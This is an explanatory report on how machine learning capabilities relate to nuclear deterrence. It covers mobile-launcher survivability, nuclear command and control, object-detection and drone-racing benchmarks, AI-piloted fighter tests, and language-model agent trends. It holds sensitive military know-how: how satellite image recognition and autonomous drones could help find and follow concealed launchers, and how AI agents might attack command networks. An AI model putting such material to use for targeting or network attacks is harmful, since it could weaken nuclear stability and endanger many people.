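# Machine learning capability trends and nuclear forces

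## What nuclear deterrence depends on and what machine learning does

In machine learning, a computer adjusts a mathematical model until it fits a large set of examples, whereas older software follows rules written by a programmer. Since 2012 machine learning has made computers far better at recognising objects in images, controlling vehicles and working with language. All nine states with nuclear weapons (China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have shown interest in bringing it into their armed forces, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2024). Many nuclear weapons are safe only while an opponent cannot find them, and their owners may have only minutes to judge whether an attack has begun. Machine learning is relevant to both problems because finding weapons and identifying an attack depend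 partly on recognising patterns in data.

### How nuclear forces survive an attack

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by ensuring that the attacker would lose more than it could gain. This works only if the defender has second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command rather than its cities. Its usual purpose is damage limitation, which means destroying weapons before launch or intercepting them afterwards to reduce the retaliation a state would suffer. Even a counterforce attack that would leave some targets intact could tempt a government that already believes war is coming.

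In a policy brief, Harvard University's Belfer Center lists three ways military planners have protected their arsenals: hardening, concealment and redundancy. Different weapons rely on different methods.

Silos rely on hardening and numbers for protection. Their reinforced concrete forces an attacker to land a warhead very close to each one. The United States has 400 Minuteman III intercontinental missiles in 450 silos, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on strategic forces. Since each missile now carries a single warhead, an attacker would use at least one warhead to destroy one US warhead. Better image recognition changes little here, because the silos' locations are already public.

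A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile, and it survives by moving and hiding. Russia keeps more of its intercontinental missiles on such vehicles than in silos. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes what an attacker would face. A long-range ballistic missile takes 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and the launcher can drive away in that time. The attacker could respond by covering every place the launcher might have reached. That would take between several and a dozen warheads if the launcher has to stay on one road, and at least several dozen if it can choose among roads or leave them. At three dozen warheads per launcher, attacking forty launchers would take 1,440, slightly more than the 1,419 that the United States had deployed on all its missiles and bombers in March 2023. Imperfect concealment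 is therefore enough if it leaves the launchers' positions so uncertain that the attack would take too many warheads. Anything that reduces this uncertainty also reduces the number of warheads needed.

Nuclear-armed ballistic missile submarines rely on staying undetected, and the US government considers them the most survivable part of its nuclear force. The US Navy has 14, with 20 missiles each. But a submarine in port is a fixed, vulnerable target. Bombers are also vulnerable on the ground, so in a crisis their crews disperse to other airfields or take off early.

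Fetter and Sankaran point out that an opponent can threaten mobile weapons without tracking them continuously. If it detects preparations to leave base, it may see a last chance to strike before the weapons scatter. China may be more exposed to this than most nuclear states. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) estimates its stockpile at about 620 warheads. Kristensen (2026) judges that China keeps nearly all of them in storage, with perhaps 34 mounted on missiles as of January 2026, though he gives that figure with considerable uncertainty. A force kept in storage needs more preparation before it is ready, and more of that activity could show up in satellite images.

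Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressure to strike first. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that war can still happen under stable conditions, but only by deliberate choice. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, use a wider definition that also requires that no state have an incentive to build more weapons. Some actions improve stability only under the narrower definition. For example, a state that begins to doubt its hidden launchers might build several hundred silos, which could restore its confidence in a crisis but feed an arms race.

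### From warning to launch

Weapons that survive an attack are useless if nobody can order their launch. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, comprises the sensors, networks, people and procedures that warn of attack and carry launch orders. The American system has about 250 separate parts, and Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe it as a patchwork that grew over decades. It has to meet the "always/never" requirement that an authorised order always gets through and that a launch never happens by accident or without the President's authority. These two aims conflict because whatever makes launching quicker and surer also leaves less chance to catch a mistake.

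The United States has published more about its procedure than other states have, so the steps below are American. Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust of a missile within minutes of liftoff. Later, radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain detect the warheads in space. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3 uses the term "dual phenomenology" for basing an assessment on two independent sources that work on different physical principles. A fault or an odd reflection that misleads one kind of sensor is unlikely to mislead the other in the same way, which matters because there have been false alarms in the past.

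If the warning looks real, the President joins an emergency call with the defence secretary and the most senior military officers, who describe the attack and the options. The President alone decides, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's account of launch authority. The President picks from prepared war plans, proves his identity with a personal code and gives the order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, the headquarters in Nebraska that runs the nuclear forces. Messages then go out to silos, submarines and bombers.

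All this may have to happen very quickly. Missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that the President would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. Fetter and Sankaran worked through an attack from a Russian missile base on the silos around Minot, North Dakota. For every missile in the silos to escape, the launch order has to come at least 9 minutes before impact. With ordinary warheads, that leaves 14 minutes after radar confirmation for the emergency call and the order. A hypersonic glide vehicle, which flies lower and can manoeuvre, would come into radar view 9 minutes later and arrive 3 minutes sooner, cutting the 14 minutes to 2.

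Launch on warning is a policy or option of firing after sensors report an attack and before warheads land. It protects silo-based missiles without further hardening of the silos, but it relies entirely on the sensors being right. The United States keeps the option for its silo missiles, provided that both satellites and radars have detected the attack. President Putin said in 2022 that Russian doctrine rests on launch on warning, but outsiders do not know whether Russia also requires radar confirmation. China appears to be moving towards the same policy. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* reports the Pentagon as saying that China is working towards an "early warning counterstrike" and that it test-fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early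 Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think that the Chinese arrangement probably lacks confirmation by a second kind of sensor. A government that is confident its submarines are hidden can wait to see whether a warning was true, so it depends less on its warning system.

### What a trained model is

Computers have been part of this chain since the 1960s, but they ran on hand-written rules. A rule might raise an alert if a bright infrared source appears, burns for a set number of seconds and climbs along a path that a rocket could follow. SIPRI describes such software as predictable and transparent, since its behaviour follows directly from what the developers wrote. But somebody must keep adding rules as new situations arise, and nobody has written rules that reliably distinguish a missile launcher from a timber lorry in any light, at any angle and under any netting.

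Machine learning removes the need to write the rules by hand. Fetter and Sankaran give the example of a program that sorts pictures into cars, trucks and boats. Engineers start with a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, and set those numbers at random. They feed in a picture that a person has labelled "truck". At first, the network's output is little better than a guess. A procedure called backpropagation calculates how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After many passes through a very large collection of pictures, errors become rare. Engineers can then apply the model to new pictures, hoping that the weights have captured what trucks have in common and not the peculiarities of the training pictures.

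What comes out is a set of scores, one for each category. A standard formula turns the raw scores *z* into confidences that add up to one:

*confidence in category i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … )*

Raw scores of 4 for truck, 2 for car and 1 for boat give confidences of about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The formula only compares the available categories, so a confidence of 84 per cent does not necessarily mean that the program is right 84 times in 100. Given a bus or a bare hillside, it will still divide the whole hundred per cent among truck, car and boat, sometimes with a very high figure for one of them. The user also has to choose how much confidence counts as a detection. Lowering this threshold means that the detector misses fewer launchers but has a higher false-positive rate, the share of harmless objects that it wrongly flags, and raising the threshold has the opposite effect.

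The hillside is an extreme case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Milder cases can also do a lot of damage. Fetter and Sankaran describe a US Air Force experiment with a target-recognition program whose training data came from a sensor looking for a single missile at a slanting angle. When testers gave it data from a sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25 per cent of the time while reporting a success rate of 90 per cent. The false confidence is arguably worse than the low accuracy, because a commander who saw the 90 per cent figure would have had no hint that anything was wrong. Fetter and Sankaran also cite laboratory work in which networks trained on one kind of image distortion outperformed people on that kind but did very poorly on another.

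Hand-written software can also fail in conditions its designers did not plan for. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Patriot missile defence system failed against Iraqi missiles that broke up as they fell, and it took eleven software changes to fix the problem. There was time to make those changes during the war, but a counterforce attack would have to work the first time. The opponent may never have rehearsed its full set of decoys and camouflage where satellites could record it, so the most useful training examples may not exist in peacetime.

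Language models are built by the same process on a much larger scale. Engineers train them on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then adjust them with smaller, more specialised sets of examples. The method spread quickly after 2017, when Google introduced a network design called the transformer, whose results improve fairly predictably as data and computing power increase. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools and reacting to the results.

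### Matching capabilities to nuclear tasks

Image recognition most directly affects mobile launchers. Satellites now collect far more pictures than analysts can look through, and a classifier could pick out the few that might show a launcher. The US military has funded research into using this method to spot preparations for missile launches, including North Korean ones. Related methods can sort sounds and radio signals, which is why SIPRI counts anti-submarine warfare among the possible uses.

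A mobile launcher can move after it is found, so an attacker would want autonomous aircraft or undersea craft that can follow a moving target, or weapons that can steer themselves to it. Fetter and Sankaran consider it possible in principle for autonomous vehicles to do this by combining updates from small satellites with recognition software running on data from their own sensors.

Language models matter more for NC3. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning, Decision Support, and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) divides the system into the three parts named in its title, and a model that can read reports, merge them and draft options would clearly fit into decision support. Su and colleagues think faster analysis might give leaders more time, but they also point out that there have been very few nuclear crises for a model to learn from, and more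 computing power would not fill that gap. Agents that can write and run code might also be used to attack the command networks themselves. Cortino and Murphy note that the Pentagon is moving NC3 towards internet-like networks, and they warn that an AI-assisted intrusion could disrupt orders or sensor data, or look to its victims like the start of a larger attack.

The defender can use most of this as well, so a gain in capability does not determine which side benefits. Software could generate false radio traffic, and Fetter and Sankaran think a state could cheaply field hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one.

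Nobody has observed machine learning in a nuclear war. Horowitz writes that "we lack the evidence to make an empirical assessment" even of its peacetime use in nuclear forces. All the evidence is therefore indirect and comes from test scores, trials on satellite images, calculations, simulated crises, experiments on people, and wars fought without nuclear weapons. Applying any of it to a nuclear conflict requires a further argument.

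## Benchmarks of image recognition and autonomous control since 2012

Benchmark scores are the most plentiful of these kinds of evidence. A benchmark is a standard test, usually a set of problems with known answers, that developers use to compare their programs. Scores in image recognition and vehicle control have risen greatly since 2012, but most of the tests are much easier than finding and following a mobile launcher.

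### How a network finds objects in a picture

The network receives a digital picture as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. In the most common older design, the first layer slides small grids of weights across the picture. Each grid gives a high number wherever the pixels beneath it match a simple pattern, such as an edge. Later layers do the same with the output of earlier ones, so they respond to larger combinations, such as a corner, a wheel or a row of wheels. Training, rather than a programmer, determines these patterns.

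A classifier gives one label to a whole picture, whereas a detector also has to work out how many objects there are and where. In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) describe a model from Meta that does this with a fixed number of slots, each for at most one object. For each slot, the network estimates a box and a score for how well the box's contents match what the user asked for, then revises both over several layers. It also calculates a single score for whether the object is anywhere in the picture, and multiplies each slot's score by it. A convincing lookalike can therefore score 0.9 in its own box but end up at 0.18 if the picture's overall score is 0.2, and the program would normally discard it.

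Detectors for aerial images also predict an angle and draw a tilted box, because vehicles seen from above can point in any direction. An upright box around a diagonally parked launcher 15 metres long and 3 metres wide would cover about 3.6 times the launcher's own area, and most of the box would be road or trees. *OBB-PBD* (2026) traces a family of tilted-box detectors to an aerial benchmark called DOTA.

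### How testers calculate a detection score

To decide whether a box is correct, testers compare it with one drawn by a person:

*overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them*

The usual minimum overlap is 0.5, which is stricter than it sounds for a long, thin object. If the predicted box for the launcher is the right size but one metre too far to the side, the overlap is exactly 0.5.

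Testers then rank all the program's boxes for one category by score and work down the list. At each step they calculate precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is the average of precision across all levels of recall. Suppose a picture contains two aircraft and the program's three boxes, from highest score to lowest, are right, wrong and right. Precision is 1 when the program finds the first aircraft and 2/3 when it finds the second, so average precision is about 83 per cent. Testers average the results for all categories to get the headline figure, which researchers call AP50 when the minimum overlap is 0.5. Some tests are stricter. *LOGOS* (2026), for example, averages the results for ten minimum overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95. Scores from the two methods are not comparable.

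Average precision uses confidence figures only to rank the boxes, so a program can score well even if those figures are far too high, as they were in the Air Force experiment that Fetter and Sankaran described. Carion and colleagues similarly complain that a model with a good average precision can still be hard to use in practice. Their own test ignores any box with a confidence below 0.5, as a user would.

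### Progress in image recognition

Military software for recognising targets is much older than the current methods. Pierson, in *Sensing the Threat*, recalls that changes in weather, lighting or terrain could easily disrupt the programs of the 1980s and 1990s. Pierson was director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite pictures for the US government.

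The turning point was the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. Each program had five guesses per photograph. The best conventional entry failed on all five guesses for 26.2 per cent of the photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network that cut this to 15.3 per cent. By 2015 the best error rate was 3.6 per cent, below the roughly 5 per cent of a person who had practised for the test. Neural networks were decades old, but large labelled collections and cheap graphics chips fast enough to train on them were new.

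Object detection improved more slowly. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes containing 80 categories of objects, the winner of the 2015 contest had an average precision of about 37 on the stricter scale. SAM 3 scored 56.4 in 2025 without training on COCO's examples.

The larger change is that users can now describe the objects they want found. Older detectors could find only the categories in their training labels. Meta's SAM 3 takes a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and outlines every match in the picture. The previous version could outline any object, but the user had to click on it first. Meta trained SAM 3 on 5.2 million images with four million different phrases, using other AI models to check many of the labels. The test included phrases for plausible objects missing from the picture, and the scale combined the quality of the outlines with the ability to tell whether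 the object was there. SAM 3 scored 54.1, compared with 24.6 for the strongest earlier system and 72.8 for people.

The SAM 3 paper reports two other results that matter more for hunting launchers. In a smaller experiment, raising the number of misleading phrases per picture in the training data from none to thirty improved the model's ability to tell whether an object was present. Its score rose from 0.44 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. An attacker would likewise want training examples of the opponent's decoys. On RF100-VL, a benchmark made up of specialised image collections, SAM 3's average precision was 15.2, but it rose to 36.5 after the developers trained the model on ten examples. A general model therefore reduces, but does not eliminate, the need for examples of an unusual target.

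Unlabelled satellite images are far easier to get than labelled ones. Developers can hide parts of each image and train a network to fill them in, so that it learns what roads, roofs and fields look like before anyone labels an object. NASA and IBM trained Prithvi-EO-2.0 (2024) this way on 4.2 million samples. The images have 30-metre pixels, which are useful for studying floods and crops, but a 15-metre launcher would be only half a pixel long. Meta used a related method to train a version of its DINOv3 model (2025) on 493 million satellite image tiles with 0.6-metre pixels, in which the same launcher would be 25 pixels long.

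DOTA is the standard test for detecting objects in overhead images. Its first version has 2,806 images with 188,282 labelled objects in 15 categories, including planes, ships, vehicles, bridges and tennis courts. A later version adds labels to the same images for objects up to ten pixels in size. *FGAA-FPN* (2026) reports a total of 403,318 labelled objects in that version. DIOR-R, another common test, has 23,463 images and 20 categories, according to *Gradient-Guided Orientation Learning for Weakly Supervised Oriented Object Detection* (2026).

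*ABBSPO* (2025) gives results by category for Oriented R-CNN, a widely used detector, which was retrained and then tested on 458 DOTA images kept out of training. The overall AP50 was 72.1. It was 90.8 for tennis courts, 89.3 for planes and 84.9 for large vehicles, but only 68.6 for small vehicles, 53.8 for bridges and 46.8 for helicopters. Newer designs do better overall. Strip R-CNN (2025) reached 82.75 on DOTA's official test images, though a direct comparison with the 72.1 is unreliable because the test images and training data differed.

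### How a program learns to fly

Engineers train programs to control vehicles through reinforcement learning, or trial and error, because nobody knows the ideal motor command for each moment of a flight and so there are no labelled answers to copy. The program acts, a formula scores the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the program's weights to make higher-scoring actions more likely. This takes a huge number of attempts, and most of the early ones end in a crash, so the training happens in simulation.

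*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a racing drone from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. In most training runs, the simulated drone earned points for progress towards the next gate and lost them for crashing or turning its camera away from the gate. The resulting neural network has just three layers of 64 units. It runs on a small processor aboard the drone and sends new commands to the motors 500 times a second.

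No simulation matches a real drone exactly, so the Delft team randomly varied the simulated drone's drag, motor response and other properties, by 40 or 50 per cent in most runs. The network therefore had to work on many slightly different drones. The real drone behaved like one more variation, and the network flew it without further training. Average lap times in simulation were close to the real ones, but crash rates were not, because the simulator did not reproduce the camera errors that caused some of the real crashes.

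A drone must also determine its position. Most use satellite signals, which an opponent can jam. Radio jamming does not affect motion sensors, but their errors build up quickly. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in measured acceleration shifts the estimated position by 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. A drone can correct this drift if its camera software recognises something whose position is known. The Delft drone used the corners of the racing gates for this. Over open country, software can match the view below with stored satellite pictures, and cruise missiles used a simpler version of this method in the 1980s. Matching software trained by machine learning can cope better with changes of season and light, but open sea or fresh snow may have no distinctive features to match.

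Automatic guidance in the last stretch of flight is an easier problem. An operator picks a target in the video, and the software follows it from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Both sides in Ukraine have used this kind of guidance. SAM 3's tracker illustrates the method. It carries the object's outline forward from the previous frame, compares it with detections in the new one, and periodically replaces the outline with a confident detection to stop errors accumulating. This guidance doesn't solve the search problem, because a person has already found and identified the target.

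### From Go to dogfights

In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. It had learned first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. Go suits this method because the rules never change, both players see the whole board, and a computer can simulate the game perfectly.

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest of simulated dogfights in which a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, which it would have to find for itself in real air combat.

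The next tests used a real aircraft. In December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), AI agents piloted the X-62A, a modified F-16, on 12 flights against simulated adversaries. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the testers began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Two safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and never had to take over, as Defense News (2024) noted. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. The tests are evidence that a learned program can fly a fighter safely at close quarters, but DARPA did not publish a score, so outsiders cannot tell whether it fights better than a human pilot.

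Tests in 2026 focused more on sensors and longer distances. In August, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reported that agents had flown the X-62A through 27 interceptions of airborne targets over eight flights, using a pod that detects an aircraft's heat. One target was a real T-38 jet trainer, according to *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026). In November, the Swedish company Saab announced that its own agent, trained in simulation, had controlled a Gripen E fighter in combat scenarios beyond visual range. *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* (Singsit, 2026) describes the agent as flying the aircraft autonomously.

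Cooperation between crewed and uncrewed aircraft is less advanced. Anduril's uncrewed YFQ-44A has flown alongside F-35 fighters, but the company is still working towards a true demonstration of the two operating as a team, according to Newdick's *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (2026).

### Drone races against champions

Drone racing offers better public evidence because the organisers publish times and the human opponents are among the best in the world. Bahnam and colleagues give these top speeds for autonomous drones:

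| Year | Event or system | Top speed (metres per second) | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Robotics conference race, Daejeon | 0.6 | Drones raced only each other |
| 2019 | AlphaPilot series | 9.2 | Human pilots remained faster |
| 2022 | Swift, University of Zurich | 22 | Beat champions on an indoor track |
| 2025 | MonoRace, Delft | 28.2 | Beat three world champions |

Swift's developers had used an external motion-tracking system to train part of its software. The organisers of the April 2025 race in Abu Dhabi banned such aids and allowed each drone one forward-facing camera and its motion sensors. The drones flew two laps through 11 gates, each 1.5 metres wide, in an indoor hall.

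The Delft drone's fastest time was 16.56 seconds, well ahead of the best times of the two human pilots who got furthest in the tournament, 19.71 and 20.74 seconds. The knockout victories are weaker evidence, because none of the three champions finished a heat against the drone, and neither side finished in the final. The drone was also unreliable at full speed. The version that won the solo time trial completed five of its seven flights, while a much slower version completed 88 per cent of its 43 flights.

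In January 2026 the organisers staged a longer contest, a best-of-nine match between the human champion Minchan Kim and a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. Kim won 5–4. The drone was by then fast enough to win but lost because of its errors. According to Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, Kim often let the drone lead in the early heats and flew cleanly while waiting for it to crash. One of the institute's researchers said that unfamiliar lighting could disrupt the drone's camera and air disturbed by another drone could disrupt its sensors, and that the drone, unlike Kim, could not recover from a knock.

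These courses were also known in advance, whereas Anduril's AI Grand Prix in 2026 did not reveal the exact gate positions. It also gave every team the same drone. Brejlová reports in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* that 3,000 teams entered and 15 reached the semi-final in California. A team from Kazakhstan flew into the first gate at full speed and destroyed its drone. A Czech team programmed its drone to look for one gate at a time and fly through it slowly, which was enough to place ninth and qualify for the final.

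### Gains from software and limits from hardware

Most of the gains described so far came from more data, more computing power and better training. The race organisers' chief executive told DroneLife (2026) that the improvement between the 2025 and 2026 seasons came "almost entirely" from software. Software gains spread easily because anyone with the files can copy a trained network onto another drone.

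Cameras in orbit have also improved, but through engineering and money. Fetter and Sankaran compare the French SPOT satellites of 1986 to 1993, which weighed 1,800 kilograms and had a resolution of 10 metres, with Planet's 110-kilogram SkySats, which have a resolution of half a metre. The 21 SkySats together pass over a given target six times a day on average. Planet's smaller Dove satellites photograph the whole Earth daily, but at a resolution of 4 metres. The 15-metre launcher would cover about 30 by 6 pixels in a SkySat picture and less than 4 by 1 in a Dove picture. Better software cannot recover details that the camera never recorded or fill a gap of several hours between pictures. Ordinary cameras also need daylight and clear skies, while synthetic aperture radar, which uses its own motion to form detailed images, works at night and through cloud.

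Batteries severely limit the range of small drones. A racing drone can fly for only a few minutes, and five minutes at 100 kilometres per hour would take it about 8 kilometres. A launcher driving at 50 kilometres per hour covers twice that distance in 20 minutes, the time a fast ballistic missile attack might take. Larger aircraft can fly for hours, but air defences can detect them more easily.

Even without jamming, the Earth's curvature limits the range of radio links. Over flat ground, an antenna 2 metres high can reach a drone flying at 100 metres from about 47 kilometres away. If the drone descends to 5 metres, the range falls to about 15 kilometres. Automatic guidance helps with the final approach, but someone still has to send the drone the target's recent position before it loses contact.

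A wildfire contest in Alaska in the summer of 2026 tested searching, sensing and flying together. Anduril entered a fleet of autonomous aircraft that had to find test fires within an eight-hour window. Mouallem reports in *How to win an XPRIZE* that the fleet missed the first two fires and had less than two hours left to find the third. Nobody won the grand prize. One poor result is weak evidence about Anduril's aircraft, but fires give off heat and smoke, so they are probably easier to find than concealed missile launchers.

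### What benchmark scores leave out

Nobody had tried to hide the objects in DOTA. Tennis courts are fixed in place, and the planes had no netting over them to defeat the test. The racing gates made the task even easier, since they were all square and the Delft software relied heavily on that shape. Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that people adapt to gates of a different shape without any training. Pierson considers computer vision mature and blames institutions for its slow adoption, but she also warns that new equipment variants and camouflage can quickly make a model obsolete. Both claims can be true if the opponent has not yet had a reason to adapt.

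DOTA's test images also resemble its training images, because both come from one collection. Half of the collection is used for training, a sixth for validation (checking progress) and a third for testing. This split is a fair way to compare two detectors, but it keeps distribution shift small. An attacker's software might have to work in a region, season or type of weather for which it had few or no training examples.

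An average over categories can hide a complete failure in one of them. If the detector in *ABBSPO* had missed every helicopter, its overall score would have dropped by only about three points, from 72.1 to 69.0. An attacker would need to know a detector's score for one type of launcher, but neither DOTA nor DIOR-R has a category for missile launchers.

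## Benchmarks of language models, AI agents and network attack

No public benchmark covers nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) networks. But language models can now take over simulated company networks without human help, so governments have to consider what the same models could do to NC3. The models gained this ability through several changes in how developers train and use them.

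### From predicting text to carrying out tasks

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, using the same formula that turns an image classifier's scores into confidences. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty:

*penalty = −log(probability given to the actual next token)*

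A probability of 50 per cent gives a penalty of 0.69, and 1 per cent gives 4.6. To keep the penalty low over a vast amount of text, the model has to learn grammar, facts and programming languages. This training does not require it to be helpful. A model trained only this way may respond to a question with five more, because many web pages contain lists of questions.

OpenAI's main remedy was to train on human preferences. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, first paid people to write good answers for the model to copy. Other people then ranked the model's own answers, and a second network learned to give each answer a score that predicted the rankings:

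*chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))*

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73 per cent. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

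In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning before it answers. A model does a fixed amount of calculation per token, so it can work longer on a hard problem only by writing more tokens. The training rewarded correct answers to problems that could be checked, such as those in mathematics and code. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics contest, compared with 12 per cent for its earlier GPT-4o.

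Developers turn such a model into an agent by surrounding it with an ordinary program. The model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model writes the next command. Small error rates add up over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time would finish a 32-step task 72 per cent of the time, but at 95 per cent per step it would finish only 19 per cent of the time. Agents do better than these figures when they notice a mistake and try again, which is one reason long reasoning improved them so much.

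### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which an agent is expected to succeed at a given rate. The time horizon does not measure how long the agent runs, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

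METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Each agent then makes six attempts at every task. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is:

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)ᵏ)*

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *H* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With *k* at 1, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours and a 99 per cent horizon of 7 minutes. The 99 per cent horizon matters for any nuclear use that allows only one attempt, but METR does not publish it because it would need many more tasks to measure it accurately.

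Time horizons have grown exponentially, and probably faster in recent years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At those rates, horizons grow by a factor of about 4, 7 and 17 a year. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of under 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had one of 5 hours 20 minutes. Months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) warned against taking that figure literally, because its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

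The interval was so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for just five of those. By May 2026 METR was describing any figure above 16 hours as unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. The trend is therefore better evidence than any single model's horizon.

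METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse where success depended on judgement. For example, METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

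*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR has long said that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so a large gap is not surprising.

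The two main nuclear uses differ in how quickly an agent gets feedback. An agent attacking a network gets it quickly, because a command either opens a new part of the network or fails. An agent advising a president on whether a warning is real would get none until it was too late, and it would have few past crises to learn from. Rapid progress in coding is therefore stronger evidence about attacks on NC3 than about advice in a crisis. Researchers have studied crisis advice by having models play national leaders.

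### Falling costs and paid work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with roughly 47-fold over 18 months at the average rate. Estimates vary widely with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found annual falls of about 3-fold on one mathematics contest and up to 1,000-fold elsewhere. Even the slower rates would soon make a frontier capability affordable for states with small budgets.

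The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary work by testing agents on real freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Employers may still want more than the index measures. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

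### AI-accelerated research at Anthropic

If AI speeds up AI research, progress will be faster than forecasts based on past trends. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 looking for this effect. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

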